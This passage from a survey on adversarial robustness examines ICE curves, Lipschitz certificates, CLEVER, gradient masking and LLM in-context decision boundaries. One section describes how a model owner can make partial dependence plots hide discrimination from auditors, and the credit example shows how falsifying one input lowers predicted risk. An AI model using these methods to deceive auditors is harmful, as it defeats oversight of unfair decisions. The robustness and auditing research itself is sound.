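Numerical measures help when there are too many curves to inspect by eye. The largest step is the biggest change in the prediction between neighbouring points. Total variation is the sum of all these changes, ignoring their signs. If the model's label depends on whether the prediction exceeds a threshold, a third measure is the number of times the curve crosses it. The table compares the straight line with the first jagged curve, using a threshold of 0.45.

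| | Steady curve | Jagged curve |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.20, 0.26, 0.32, 0.38, 0.44, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.48, 0.22, 0.55, 0.30, 0.50 |
| Change from first to last point | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Largest step | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 1.32 |
| Threshold crossings | 1 | 5 |

A curve's total variation equals its overall change if the curve never reverses direction. The jagged curve's total variation is 1.02 more than its overall change, and all of that excess comes from moving back and forth.

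These numbers depend on the grid. Adding points between the existing ones can raise the total variation and the number of crossings but can't lower them, so the measured values are lower bounds, and two models are comparable only on the same grid. As the grid gets finer, the largest step shrinks towards zero if the curve is continuous, but if the curve has a jump, the largest step approaches the jump's height. Repeating the sweep on finer grids therefore distinguishes a jump from a steep slope.

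Dividing the largest step by the grid spacing gives a slope that the model must reach somewhere on the line. The margin bound needs a slope that the model never exceeds anywhere nearby, so no sweep can certify that a case is safe.

None of the three scores measures how close a case is to the threshold. Suppose the case's actual feature value is at the fifth point, and straight lines connect the points. On the steady curve, the prediction is 0.44 and crosses the threshold after a sixth of a grid step. On the jagged curve, the prediction is 0.30 and the nearest crossing is 0.6 of a step away, so the case with the smoother curve is more vulnerable.

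Still, more of the feature's range lies near a crossing on a jagged curve. About 36 per cent of the range is within a fifth of a grid step of a crossing on the jagged curve, compared with 8 per cent on the steady one. If actual values are spread evenly along the range, small changes will flip the label of more cases on the jagged curve. Jaggedness is therefore a justified warning about a model, although the warning may not hold for a particular case.

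### A credit model

In a notebook on testing a credit model, Hall (2019) used ICE curves to guide a search for adversarial examples. The data describe 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan in 2005, 22 per cent of whom defaulted. The 23 inputs include the credit limit, age and other personal details, and six months of bills, payments and repayment status. Hall trained the model on 20,946 customers and tested it on the other 9,054. The model scores a test customer who defaulted above one who did not about 78 per cent of the time.

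The model is a set of boosted decision trees built with the open-source library XGBoost. Hall constrained it to be monotone, so as an input rises, the predicted probability of default can only rise or only fall, depending on whether that input correlates positively or negatively with default in the data. An ICE curve of this model can't reverse direction, so it crosses any threshold at most once, and its total variation includes no back-and-forth movement.

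The most influential input is the latest repayment status. Hall swept it through 25 values, some beyond the range of the data, and also left it blank. The results below are averages over the test customers.

| Latest repayment status | Average predicted probability of default |
|---|---|
| Missing | 0.165 |
| −2 | 0.165 |
| −1 (paid on time) | 0.175 |
| 0 | 0.176 |
| 1 (one month late) | 0.261 |
| 2 (two months late) | 0.557 |
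| 3 to 10 | 0.557 |

Three quarters of the total change happens as a payment goes from one to two months late. The model also treats a customer with a missing status as safer than one who paid on time. Hall regards this as a security problem, because an applicant might benefit from leaving the field blank.

Hall then drew ICE curves for the customers with the lowest and highest predicted risk and for one at every tenth percentile in between, eleven in all. The curves followed the average closely enough for Hall to trust the average. The largest swing was for the customer at the 90th percentile, who was 24, had a credit limit of 40,000 Taiwan dollars, was two months late, and had a predicted risk of 0.595. Changing only the latest repayment status to −2 lowered the predicted risk to 0.151, close to the median customer's 0.143 at the same status. A dishonest applicant with this profile could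 get below any approval threshold between 0.151 and 0.595 by falsifying that one entry.

Hall started the adversarial search from this customer and varied four features with extreme Shapley values, which divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature. The four features were the latest repayment status, the status two months earlier and the two latest payments. Hall tested ten values for each, making 10,000 combinations, over ranges that extended 10 per cent beyond the values in the test data.

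The predictions ranged from 0.027 to 0.609. Repayment status alone, which the ICE curve had already covered, accounts for 78 per cent of the fall from 0.595 to 0.027. The prediction rose by at most 0.014 because the customer was already near the top of the model's range for these features.

The ICE curves had given no sign of strong interactions with repayment status, but the search also showed that its effect depended on the payment amounts. Hall suspects that these combinations of values don't occur in the data. The lowest scores support this, since they required a latest payment of at least 528,499 dollars from a customer whose credit limit was 40,000 and whose latest bill was 19,012.

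These are not adversarial examples in the sense used for images. Hall's search moved the latest repayment status by 42 per cent of its range and the latest payment by about 60 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for a colour value at the usual budget of 8/255. The prediction ought to change, because a customer who has paid on time is a better risk than one who is two months behind. Somebody might lie about the input, but that security problem would exist even if the decision function were perfectly smooth and accurate, and the remedy is to check the inputs.

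Reporting a customer as one month late instead of two would be closer to a small perturbation. This is the smallest possible change in this feature, and it lowers the average predicted risk from 0.557 to 0.261. It is also a more believable false report than a payment 13 times the credit limit.

Hall's last test was intended as an attack with random data, using a million rows of values within and somewhat beyond the observed ranges. But the notebook resets the random number generator to the same seed before it fills each column, so within a row every feature lies at the same fraction of its range. The test therefore swept all 23 features together along one straight line, from their lowest values to their highest, and left nearly all of the input space unexplored. A second version blanked about 15 per cent of the entries at random and produced predictions from 0.001 to 0.994.

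### Sweeping several features together

Sweeping several features together requires a direction v, which specifies how much each feature changes relative to the others. Starting from a case x₀, one plots f(x₀ + tv) as t varies. If v changes only one feature, the result is an ordinary ICE curve. There are infinitely many directions that change several features, and most are uninteresting.

*Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that chooses the sweep direction automatically. The user names a property that the model should have, such as predictions never switching between rising and falling, or never exceeding a slope of L. The method scores a sweep by the distance between its curve and the closest curve that has the property. It then searches for the direction with the highest score, and can also search over cases.

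For a slope limit (a Lipschitz limit along the line), the closest permitted curve is made of straight pieces with slopes between −L and L, fitted by least squares. With a limit of 0.10 per grid step, the steady curve in the table above scores zero. The closest permitted curve to the jagged one is 0.290, 0.390, 0.335, 0.435, 0.350, 0.450, and the squared differences between the two add up to 0.048.

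This score is sensitive to roughness that extends over much of the sweep. A very narrow spike adds little to it, even if the spike crosses the threshold and an attacker could use it. The limit also depends on each feature's scale, since a slope per year of age isn't comparable with a slope per unit of money. Inouye and colleagues illustrate the score on a single curve but use other scores in their experiments, so they provide no evidence on how well it finds vulnerable models.

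The search starts with the single feature whose sweep scores highest. It then rotates the direction through a set of angles for each pair of features and keeps the rotation that raises the score most. It repeats this until no rotation raises the score, usually within ten rounds. A cap on the number of features keeps the plot readable. On a random forest, the search found a direction with a score of 0.0016, while the best of 10,000 random directions scored 0.0007. In simulations where the researchers knew the best direction in advance, the search found it in 100 per cent of cases for directions with at most one feature, 97 per cent for at most two and 98 per cent for at most three.

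In one experiment, Inouye and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of boosted trees and a neural network on German loan applications. All three had a test accuracy of about 62 per cent, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one. For each model, the researchers varied one feature at a time across 100 applications and searched for the prediction curve that departed most from a steady rise or fall. The worst curves of the two tree models rose or fell nearly steadily, while the neural network's changed direction markedly. Choosing the curves with the largest variance, a common shortcut, missed this difference because it favours curves with a wide range, which may simply rise.

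Another experiment used a traffic sign classifier with 97 per cent test accuracy and sweeps that combined rotation, blur, brightness, colour saturation and contrast. Rotation gave the least steady curve. The model recognised a stop sign when it was upright, failed when it was partly rotated, and recognised it again when it was almost upside down. The failure is an error because a rotated stop sign is still a stop sign.

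The same reasoning doesn't apply to the sweep of a handwritten "1", which followed a direction inside a generative model that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The probability of "1" rose and fell because the image turned into a 5 and a 3, so the classifier was right to change its answer. Anyone interpreting a directional sweep therefore has to look at the inputs as well as the curve.

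None of these experiments tested whether models with erratic sweeps are easier to attack. The cap on features is also a serious limitation for images, because the most damaging small perturbations change nearly every pixel. A sweep can look for these perturbations by changing every input value by the same amount, ε, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient, and plotting the class scores as ε grows. Goodfellow and colleagues drew this plot for one handwritten digit in 2015. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the network's wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. The attack worked even though the sweep looked orderly, much as in the linear model with 3,072 inputs, where every ICE curve is straight and nearly flat.

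### Decision boundaries of language models

When a task has only two inputs, one can sweep the whole input space. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) did this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models* to study in-context learning, in which a language model infers a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Their prompts contained up to 256 pairs of numbers, each labelled with a word such as "Foo" or "Bar", followed by a new pair to classify. They repeated the query with every point on a 50 by 50 grid as the new pair (2,500 queries per plot) and coloured each point by the model's answer.

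Six models, ranging from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Llama to GPT-4o, each received 128 examples. Even when a straight line separated the two classes, all six models predicted patches of one label inside the other's region. Conventional methods such as a support vector machine drew clean boundaries on the same kind of task. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their boundaries were not noticeably smoother. Adding examples also raised accuracy but did not eliminate the patches.

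The boundaries also moved in response to changes that should not have affected them. Reordering the same 32 examples changed a Llama model's boundary, and so did swapping the label names. Storing a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 changed the predicted label mainly for inputs on which the model had been close to undecided.

Zhao and colleagues then looked for ways to smooth the boundaries. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the examples in the prompt didn't help. Fine-tuning on 1,000 artificial classification tasks smoothed them if it changed the attention layers or the layer that encodes the input, and not just the output layer. Training on straight-line tasks alone also smoothed the boundaries on curved tasks and on tasks with three or four classes. Adding examples at the points where the model was least certain was also effective.

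This is good evidence that high accuracy can coexist with an erratic decision function. But Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye, and counting label changes along the rows and columns of each grid would have allowed a proper comparison between models. For the closed models, they used the word the model generated, so randomness in generation may have added some of the specks. They also report fragmented boundaries on real text tasks, such as sentiment analysis, but they first compressed each text to two coordinates and gave the model only those. The result therefore doesn't show how the models respond to small changes in wording.

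Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, appears to make more orderly predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave it sixty labelled points and asked it to classify a 20 by 20 grid, on twenty tasks with two inputs. Simple methods based on distance to the examples, such as copying the label of the nearest one, reproduced up to 91.6 per cent of its answers. Its predictions were therefore largely systematic, although the remaining 8.4 per cent could include scattered errors. Differences in prompts and tasks may partly explain why the results differ from those of the earlier study.

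This orderliness does not extend to more inputs. On 31 benchmark datasets, Garnelo and Czarnecki combined the features at random into different numbers of columns. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as columns were added, and with 16 or more it usually did no better than always choosing the most common class. None of 252 conventional models matched more than 64.8 per cent of Claude's answers in higher dimensions. So a tidy map of two inputs is weak evidence about how the same model behaves with twenty.

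Sweeping free text is harder still because there is no short list of labels. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) treats every possible output as a separate class and defines the boundary by comparing pairs of outputs. With a vocabulary of V tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs of N tokens, there are V^N classes, so the paper aims to approximate the boundary instead of computing it.

### Where sweeps mislead

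Tree models are a common source of false alarms. A decision tree's prediction is constant between split points and jumps at each split. Boosting adds many trees together, so its predictions also change in steps. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the steps, so input gradients are useless and the largest step is a better measure. The steps come from how trees work and don't mean that the model is unusually easy to fool. In the loan experiment, the stepped models behaved more steadily than the neural network, whose predictions vary continuously.

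A coarse grid causes the opposite error. With 20 evenly spaced points across a feature's range, a spike that covers 0.5 per cent of the range has about a one in ten chance of containing a point. Placing the points where the data lie is sensible for measuring typical effects, but it can leave wide gaps. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, computes partial dependence at five points, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each feature. That may be enough to compare average effects, but 22.5 per cent of the cases lie between each neighbouring pair.

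The steeper the curve can be, the finer the grid must be. Suppose the prediction is at least m above the threshold at two neighbouring points a distance h apart, and the slope between them never exceeds L in magnitude. Between them, the curve can dip at most Lh/2 below the lower of the two predictions, so it can't cross the threshold if h is less than 2m/L. With m = 0.2 and L = 10, the spacing must be below 0.04. Using this bound requires knowing L from some other source, and it rules out crossings only along the line being swept.

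Sweeping inputs along more than one line quickly becomes impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, which form 4.7 million pairs. Sweeping each pair on a 50 by 50 grid would take nearly 12 billion queries for a single image, and it would still miss an attack that changes all the values at once.

Sweeps also create cases that could never occur. Features often depend on each other, so changing one while keeping the rest fixed can produce a customer who pays back 13 times their credit limit. Goldstein and colleagues found an example in a neural network that predicts the quality of white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted quality fell as the pH rose and then began to rise again, but there were no such wines in the range where it rose. A jaggedness score would count this reversal as much as one in the middle of the data. Marking the actual values on the curves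 makes the problem visible. The method of Inouye and colleagues can also stop a sweep where such cases are too rare under a statistical model of the training data.

It makes sense to leave out the unrealistic part of a sweep when judging how a model treats ordinary customers. But an attacker can submit any input the system accepts, so the relevant range for security is whatever the system's input checks allow, which may be much wider than the range of the training data.

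### Plots that hide a model's behaviour

Someone who controls the model can exploit these unrealistic cases. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, built models that discriminate but have partial dependence plots that look neutral. Their method keeps the original model's predictions for realistic inputs and replaces those for the unrealistic combinations that the plot creates, so that the average moves to the desired value.

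Suppose a plot averages predictions over 1,000 cases. When a sensitive feature is set to one value, 400 of the resulting combinations are realistic, and their average prediction is 0.30. The owner wants the plot to show 0.20. If the model returns an average of 0.133 for the other 600 combinations, the overall average is 0.20, even though real people with that feature value still get 0.30 on average.

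Xin and colleagues tested the method on car insurance claims and on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. They report that it hid the discrimination while keeping almost all the original predictions. Earlier attacks on these plots tampered with the data, which an auditor might notice. This method changes only the model, so it can deceive even an auditor who inspects the genuine dataset. The risk is practical because the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, expects in its guidelines that insurers that set rates with tree-based models will supply plots of how each input relates to the prediction.

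ICE curves should be harder to fake in this way. The substituted predictions would often cause a jump where a curve passes from realistic to unrealistic combinations, and plotting individual cases reveals jumps that the average hides. A more careful owner could blend the substitutes into the genuine predictions to make each curve look smooth. An auditor can counter this by sweeping only short distances around real cases, where substitutes would start to affect the predictions the owner wants to keep.

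## How well smoothness scores predict the success of attacks

A sweep describes one model along one line. Predicting attack results requires a single smoothness score for each model and a group of models to test the score on. If the score is predictive, models with smoother decision functions should lose less accuracy under attack.

### Comparing training methods

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) compares several training methods on image data. Adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training (a related method that can also learn from unlabelled images) produced both the locally smoothest networks and the most robust ones.

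Smoothness and robustness went together here, but the training may explain both. All three methods teach a network to keep its prediction at the worst nearby point that a search can find, which both flattens the function and blocks the attack. Anyone who knows how the networks were trained could predict which ones resist attack without measuring smoothness. The comparison of roughness with attack results in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* matters because a smoothness score would be more useful if it could rank networks without such training.

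A smooth function can also be accurate, according to the 2020 paper, because images from different classes are well separated in the datasets it studies. Suppose any two images with different labels are more than 2r apart. Give each class a score equal to minus the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, and pick the class with the highest score. Moving the input by one unit changes each score by at most one, so the function is smooth. A point within r of a cat picture is closer to that picture than to any image of another class, so the classifier labels every image in the dataset correctly, and no perturbation of up to r changes the label. The paper therefore attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the training methods of the time. The difficulty is finding a function that also works on new images, and the three robust methods had large gaps between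 training and test accuracy.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024), which proposes another variant of adversarial training, contains a counterexample to the simple ranking of smoother networks as more robust. It searches for the points where K, the ratio of the change in a network's output to the change in its input, is largest, and measures the network's accuracy there. Adversarially trained networks had smaller values of K than ordinary ones. But on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the new method had the highest accuracy at those points despite a relatively large K.

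The margin bound suggests how a smoother network can be less robust. Suppose the gap between one network's top two scores is 10 and changes by at most 20 per unit of input distance. Its label is then guaranteed not to change within a distance of 0.5. If a second network has a gap of 1 that changes by at most 5 per unit, the guarantee extends only to 0.2, although the slope is a quarter as steep. Ranking these networks by slope alone can therefore put them in the wrong order.

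### Certified slopes beside attack results

In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) compared proven limits on the slope of two networks with the networks' failure rates under attack. Both networks classify MNIST handwritten digits and have three hidden layers of 128 units and a test accuracy of at least 98 per cent. One had ordinary training, while the other was trained with an extra penalty on large input gradients. The researchers attacked the whole test set using PGD with eight L2 budgets, and calculated upper limits on the local Lipschitz constant around 20 randomly sampled inputs. The table shows the average limits over those inputs.

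| Radius | Slope limit, ordinary | Slope limit, penalised | Failures under attack, ordinary | Failures under attack, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 2.11% | 1.94% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The penalised network has the lower slope limit and the lower failure rate at every radius, but the sizes of the differences don't match. At a radius of 1/2, its slope limit is 24 per cent lower and its failure rate 56 per cent lower. At 1/256, its slope limit is 58 per cent lower but the failure rates are almost equal, probably because nearly all the failures are digits that the networks misread without any attack. With only two networks, a score unrelated to robustness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

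In the detailed results for a radius of 1/2, the penalised network has the same slope limit, 59.96, at all 20 inputs, so this limit alone can't be used to tell which inputs are safer. Dividing each input's margin by √2 times the limit gives a distance within which the label can't change. (The √2 is needed because the limit applies to the whole list of scores, and the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast.) These distances range from 0.00017 to 0.0174, a hundredfold difference that comes entirely from the margins.

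The guarantees are also very conservative. Choosing the best radius for each input raises the average guaranteed distance to 0.0122, six times what a cruder global limit gives. PGD with a budget of 0.5, about 41 times as large, left 95.75 per cent of the test digits correctly classified. The gap between the two distances may come partly from adversarial examples that PGD missed and partly from slope limits that are too high.

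### Lower and upper estimates

Any slope measured between two inputs, such as one read off a sweep, is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because an untested pair may have a steeper slope. The gradient norm at a single point is also a lower bound.

A certificate gives an upper limit on the constant by proving that the function is no steeper than that limit between any two inputs. The simplest certificate takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector and multiplies these factors together. For example, three layers that can each double a vector's length give a limit of 8. This limit is usually far too high, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next one stretches most.

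Xu and Sivaranjani improve on this by using the size of the region. If an input can move only a short distance, the signal entering each unit stays within a known range, and the slope of the unit's response varies less over that range than over all possible signals. Their algorithm finds these ranges for the first layer, uses them to bound the slope from the input to the second layer, and continues this way to the output. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of layers. Calculating the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network.

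A test of how tight the limits are used a randomly generated five-layer network. The gradient at the centre of the region had a length of 0.235, while multiplying the layers' factors gave 67.0.

| Radius of the region | Lowest proven limit on the slope |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 |
| 1 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.008 | 0.304 |
| 0.0016 | 0.235 |

In the smallest region, the proven upper limit matches the size of the gradient at the centre, so the Lipschitz constant is known almost exactly. At a radius of 1, it could be between 0.235 and 9.2. If the score gap at the centre were 0.9 and these were estimates of its slope, the lower figure would suggest that the whole region is safe, while the upper figure would prove safety only up to a distance of 0.098. A sampled slope therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is, while a certified slope tends to make it look less safe. Two models can be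 ranked with confidence only if one model's upper limit is below the other's lower estimate.

### More than one slope

A single slope also leaves out how far the steep part extends. The modulus of continuity ω(t) is the largest change in a function's output between any two inputs at most t apart. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of ω(t)/t over all distances t.

*Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) gives two examples where the Lipschitz constant overstates how much a function's output can change. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it becomes infinitely steep at 0, but its output never changes by more than 1. The function tanh has a constant of 1 on the interval from −100 to 100, which would allow a change of 200, but its output stays between −1 and 1.

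The margin bound guaranteed almost no safety for the steep but harmless score gap described earlier, 0.9 + 0.1 sin(1000t). But this gap's modulus of continuity, ω, never exceeds 0.2, so a gap that starts at 0.9 can't reach zero at any distance. More generally, an attack with budget ε can't change the label if the margin is larger than ω(ε).

In practice, one has to estimate ω from samples. The discrete version compares all pairs of inputs in a dataset and records the largest change in output among pairs at most t apart. It needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs. A dataset of 10,000 inputs has about 50 million pairs, so for large datasets Dölz and colleagues compare only pairs within random batches. In one test on a linear network, whose exact Lipschitz constant is easy to calculate, sampling gave 1.11 against a true value of 1.12.

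Sampling can also expose a faulty certificate. Dölz and colleagues report that ECLipsE, an earlier program by Xu and Sivaranjani, underestimated the Lipschitz constant of four networks that predict Californian house prices. A supposed upper limit is wrong if it falls below a correctly measured slope, even if the program's theory guarantees the limit, so a quick sample is a worthwhile check on the software.

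One weakness of the discrete modulus as a predictor of attacks is that it is zero by construction at any distance shorter than that between the two closest inputs in the dataset, because there are no pairs to compare. Unmodified images are usually much further apart than an attacker's budget, so one would have to add perturbed copies, and the result would then depend on the choice of perturbations as much as roughness does. Dölz and colleagues use the measure mainly to compare networks with the data. An overfitted network varied more than the house prices did, and an underfitted one hardly varied at any distance. This comparison is a useful test of fit, but it doesn't show how well the modulus predicts attacks.

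### Penalising the slope

Comparisons between existing models can't show whether smoothness itself protects them. Changing the smoothness while keeping the rest of the training the same is a more direct test. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, did this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + (λ/2) × average of ‖J‖².

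Here J is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input value, ‖J‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a 784-pixel image of a digit and ten classes, J has 7,840 entries. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass through the network per class. Hoffman and colleagues instead draw a random combination of the ten scores, compute its gradient in one pass, and multiply the gradient's squared length by ten. This estimate is correct on average, and its errors largely cancel over a batch of images. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on digits and at most twice as long in their other tests.

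The table gives test accuracy and the size of J for two small networks. Weight decay and dropout are standard methods for preventing overfitting. Weight decay penalises large parameters, and dropout switches off random units during training.

| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: ‖J‖ | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: ‖J‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
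| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |

The penalty reduced the slope about thirtyfold on both datasets and lowered accuracy only slightly or not at all. Dropout gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 but also the steepest function, so good test accuracy does not indicate a small slope.

On digits, the penalised networks were the most resistant to random noise, to PGD and to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is slower and searches for the smallest successful perturbation. They also did better than adversarially trained networks, but this comparison favours the penalty because the adversarial training used a single-step attack of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the PGD test allowed changes of up to 32/255, or about 0.125. On CIFAR-10, the penalty again helped against noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack,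 but the PGD results were mixed when the researchers combined it with adversarial training.

The penalty reduced the networks' slope thirtyfold, but Hoffman and colleagues estimate that it can typically only double the distance to a successful attack before clean accuracy drops much. This is probably because a network can partly reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores, which lowers the slope and the margin together without moving the decision boundary.

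In slices through the input space, the regions that the digit network assigned to each class had ragged edges when it was trained without regularisation. Weight decay smoothed the edges without necessarily moving them away from the images, whereas the Jacobian penalty pushed them outwards. This difference matters because only the distance to the boundary limits an attacker, however smooth the boundary looks in a plot.

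On ImageNet, the penalty improved resistance to attacks but made no visible difference under random noise. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that the network was already robust to the noise. If so, a score based on random noise would not have shown the improvement. They call these results preliminary because they did only one run at each strength of the penalty.

All these tests predate AutoAttack, which lowered many robustness figures based on weaker attacks. Xu and Sivaranjani later found the same gain on digits, but they too used PGD. In the 2019 results, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on some CIFAR-10 images however large the perturbation. A large enough change can turn any image into one from another class, so these failures are a reason for caution about the results. Hoffman and colleagues had not tuned the attack carefully for these networks. The direction of the effect is well supported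 on small networks, but the effect could be considerably smaller under a stronger attack.

### When gradients disappear

Hoffman and colleagues also tried defensive distillation, which during training divides a network's scores by a "temperature", such as 100, before turning them into probabilities. Users then run the network at a temperature of 1. The network appeared robust to gradient attacks at that setting, but was fragile when the researchers attacked it at a temperature of 100.

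The network can learn much larger scores to make up for the division by the temperature. Suppose the score for "cat" is 1,000 higher than the score for "dog". At a temperature of 1, the probability of "dog" is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and the loss has no usable gradient. At a temperature of 100, the lead shrinks to 10, the probability is about 0.00005, and the gradient points the attacker towards the boundary. The labels and the distance to the boundary are the same at both temperatures. The network would look extremely smooth if measured by the slope of its probabilities at a temperature of 1, but extremely steep if measured by the slope of its raw scores.

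This is gradient masking, and it is the main way in which smoothness scores fail. The best-known case concerns CLEVER, a score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It estimates the margin bound by sampling:

1. Draw many batches of random points from a ball around the input.
2. At each point, compute the length of the gradient of the gap between the predicted class and a rival.
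3. Keep the largest length from each batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to these maxima, and take that end as the steepest slope L in the ball.
5. Divide the margin by L, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

The fourth step is needed because the largest sampled slope underestimates the steepest slope in the region. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope from the sample. The approach is still in use, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) lists it among the methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. Weng and colleagues found that CLEVER agreed with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed. They also cited the higher scores of networks with defensive distillation as evidence for CLEVER, but this is weak support because such networks can be fragile.

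Goodfellow (2018) objected that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a model. Suppose the gap is 0.9 and falls by 3 per unit in the steepest direction, so the boundary is 0.3 away. Now suppose the model first rounds every colour value to the nearest of the 256 standard levels. Ordinary digital images already use these levels, so their labels stay the same, and the boundary hardly moves. But the scores are now constant except for jumps where the rounding changes. The gradient is zero at practically every point one could sample, so L is zero and CLEVER gives its highest possible value, even though the model is no safer.

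The scores needn't be flat everywhere for this to happen. Suppose the gap stays at 0.9 until the input has moved 0.1 in one particular direction, then drops to −0.1 within the next 0.001. The slope of that drop is 1,000. In 3,072 dimensions, random points from a ball of radius 0.5 hardly move in any one direction, so practically no sample reaches the drop, and no statistical fit can recover a steep slope from samples taken only where the gap is flat. PGD started near the input also fails because it has no gradient to follow, and its failure seems to confirm the smoothness score. But an attacker can succeed with a step of about 0.1 by copying a perturbation from another network whose scores decline gradually in the same direction.

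In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attacker, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. For defences with a step such as rounding, the attack runs the real model forwards but replaces that step with a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient backwards. In the example above, treating the rounded value as equal to the original restores the slope of 3.

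Weng and colleagues made the same substitution in their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), and tested it on a 121-layer ImageNet network. They also derived a second version of the score for functions whose slope changes smoothly, which accounts for how fast the slope changes. The substitution handles Goodfellow's rounding example, which falls outside CLEVER's theory anyway because a function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. But the evaluator has to know which part of the model hides the gradient and find a good substitute for it. If the function changes abruptly inside the network itself, there is nothing to replace. CLEVER also still only estimates a lower bound on the attack distance, and the estimate can be too high.

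### Models that change too little

A model can also be robust because it ignores changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to handwritten digits that alter the true class. For each of 100 digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits to line them up with the original, then moved the original towards the closest match as far as the L∞ budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

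When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program's changes led people to label 37 per cent of the digits differently, and hand-made changes did so for 88 per cent. The researchers gave these images to a network with a certificate, which is a proof, in this case for 87 per cent of test digits, that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its prediction away from the original label. The network kept the original label on 96 per cent of the program's images, roughly as expected from the proof. Although the proof was correct, the network's answers matched the human labels on only 63 per cent of the program's images and 12 per cent of the hand-made ones, because the original label was no longer right for many of them.

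More robust models agreed with people less often. On the successful automatic changes at a budget of 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51 per cent of the time, while a model with 60 per cent robust accuracy at that budget agreed 8 per cent of the time. These percentages come from only 37 images, but a second experiment supports them. In it, networks trained against larger perturbations agreed less with human labels. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones.

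Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST digits are centred and tidied up, and ambiguous shapes halfway between a 3 and a 5 are rare. The argument about separated classes has the same limitation, because images in a dataset can be far apart while inputs missing from the dataset lie close by and belong to a different class. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

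A budget of 0.4 is extreme. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255, about three times as large, can reliably mislead people on that dataset. For photographs at the usual budget, too much sensitivity is probably still the greater danger. But a model that never changes its answer gets the best smoothness score, so optimising harder for the score makes too little sensitivity more likely.

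### What to report with a score

Predicting attack success from a slope also requires the margin at the same inputs, the norm, and the radius over which the slope holds. If the slope is certified, these values give a distance within which no attack can succeed. The shortest successful attack gives a distance at which the label changes, and the nearest boundary lies between the two distances. If an attack succeeds within the certified distance, the certificate or the software contains an error. A sampled slope gives no such guarantee, so an assessment that uses one must rely mainly on attack results.

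A failed gradient attack is weak confirmation of a smoothness score's prediction, because masked gradients make both the attack and the score unreliable. The evaluation should therefore include a gradient-free search and perturbations copied from other models. It should also raise the perturbation budget until robust accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy levels off above zero at a budget large enough to turn any image uniformly grey, the attack is broken, and its failure at smaller budgets is weak evidence of robustness.

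Checking clean accuracy rules out the model that always answers "cat", but not the certified digit network. A claim about large perturbation budgets therefore also needs test images that have been changed enough to alter their true class. A claim that the score predicts the success of attacks in general should be tested on a set of models that includes many with the same kind of training. Otherwise, the score may only reflect which models had adversarial training.

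## What theory predicts augmentation will do

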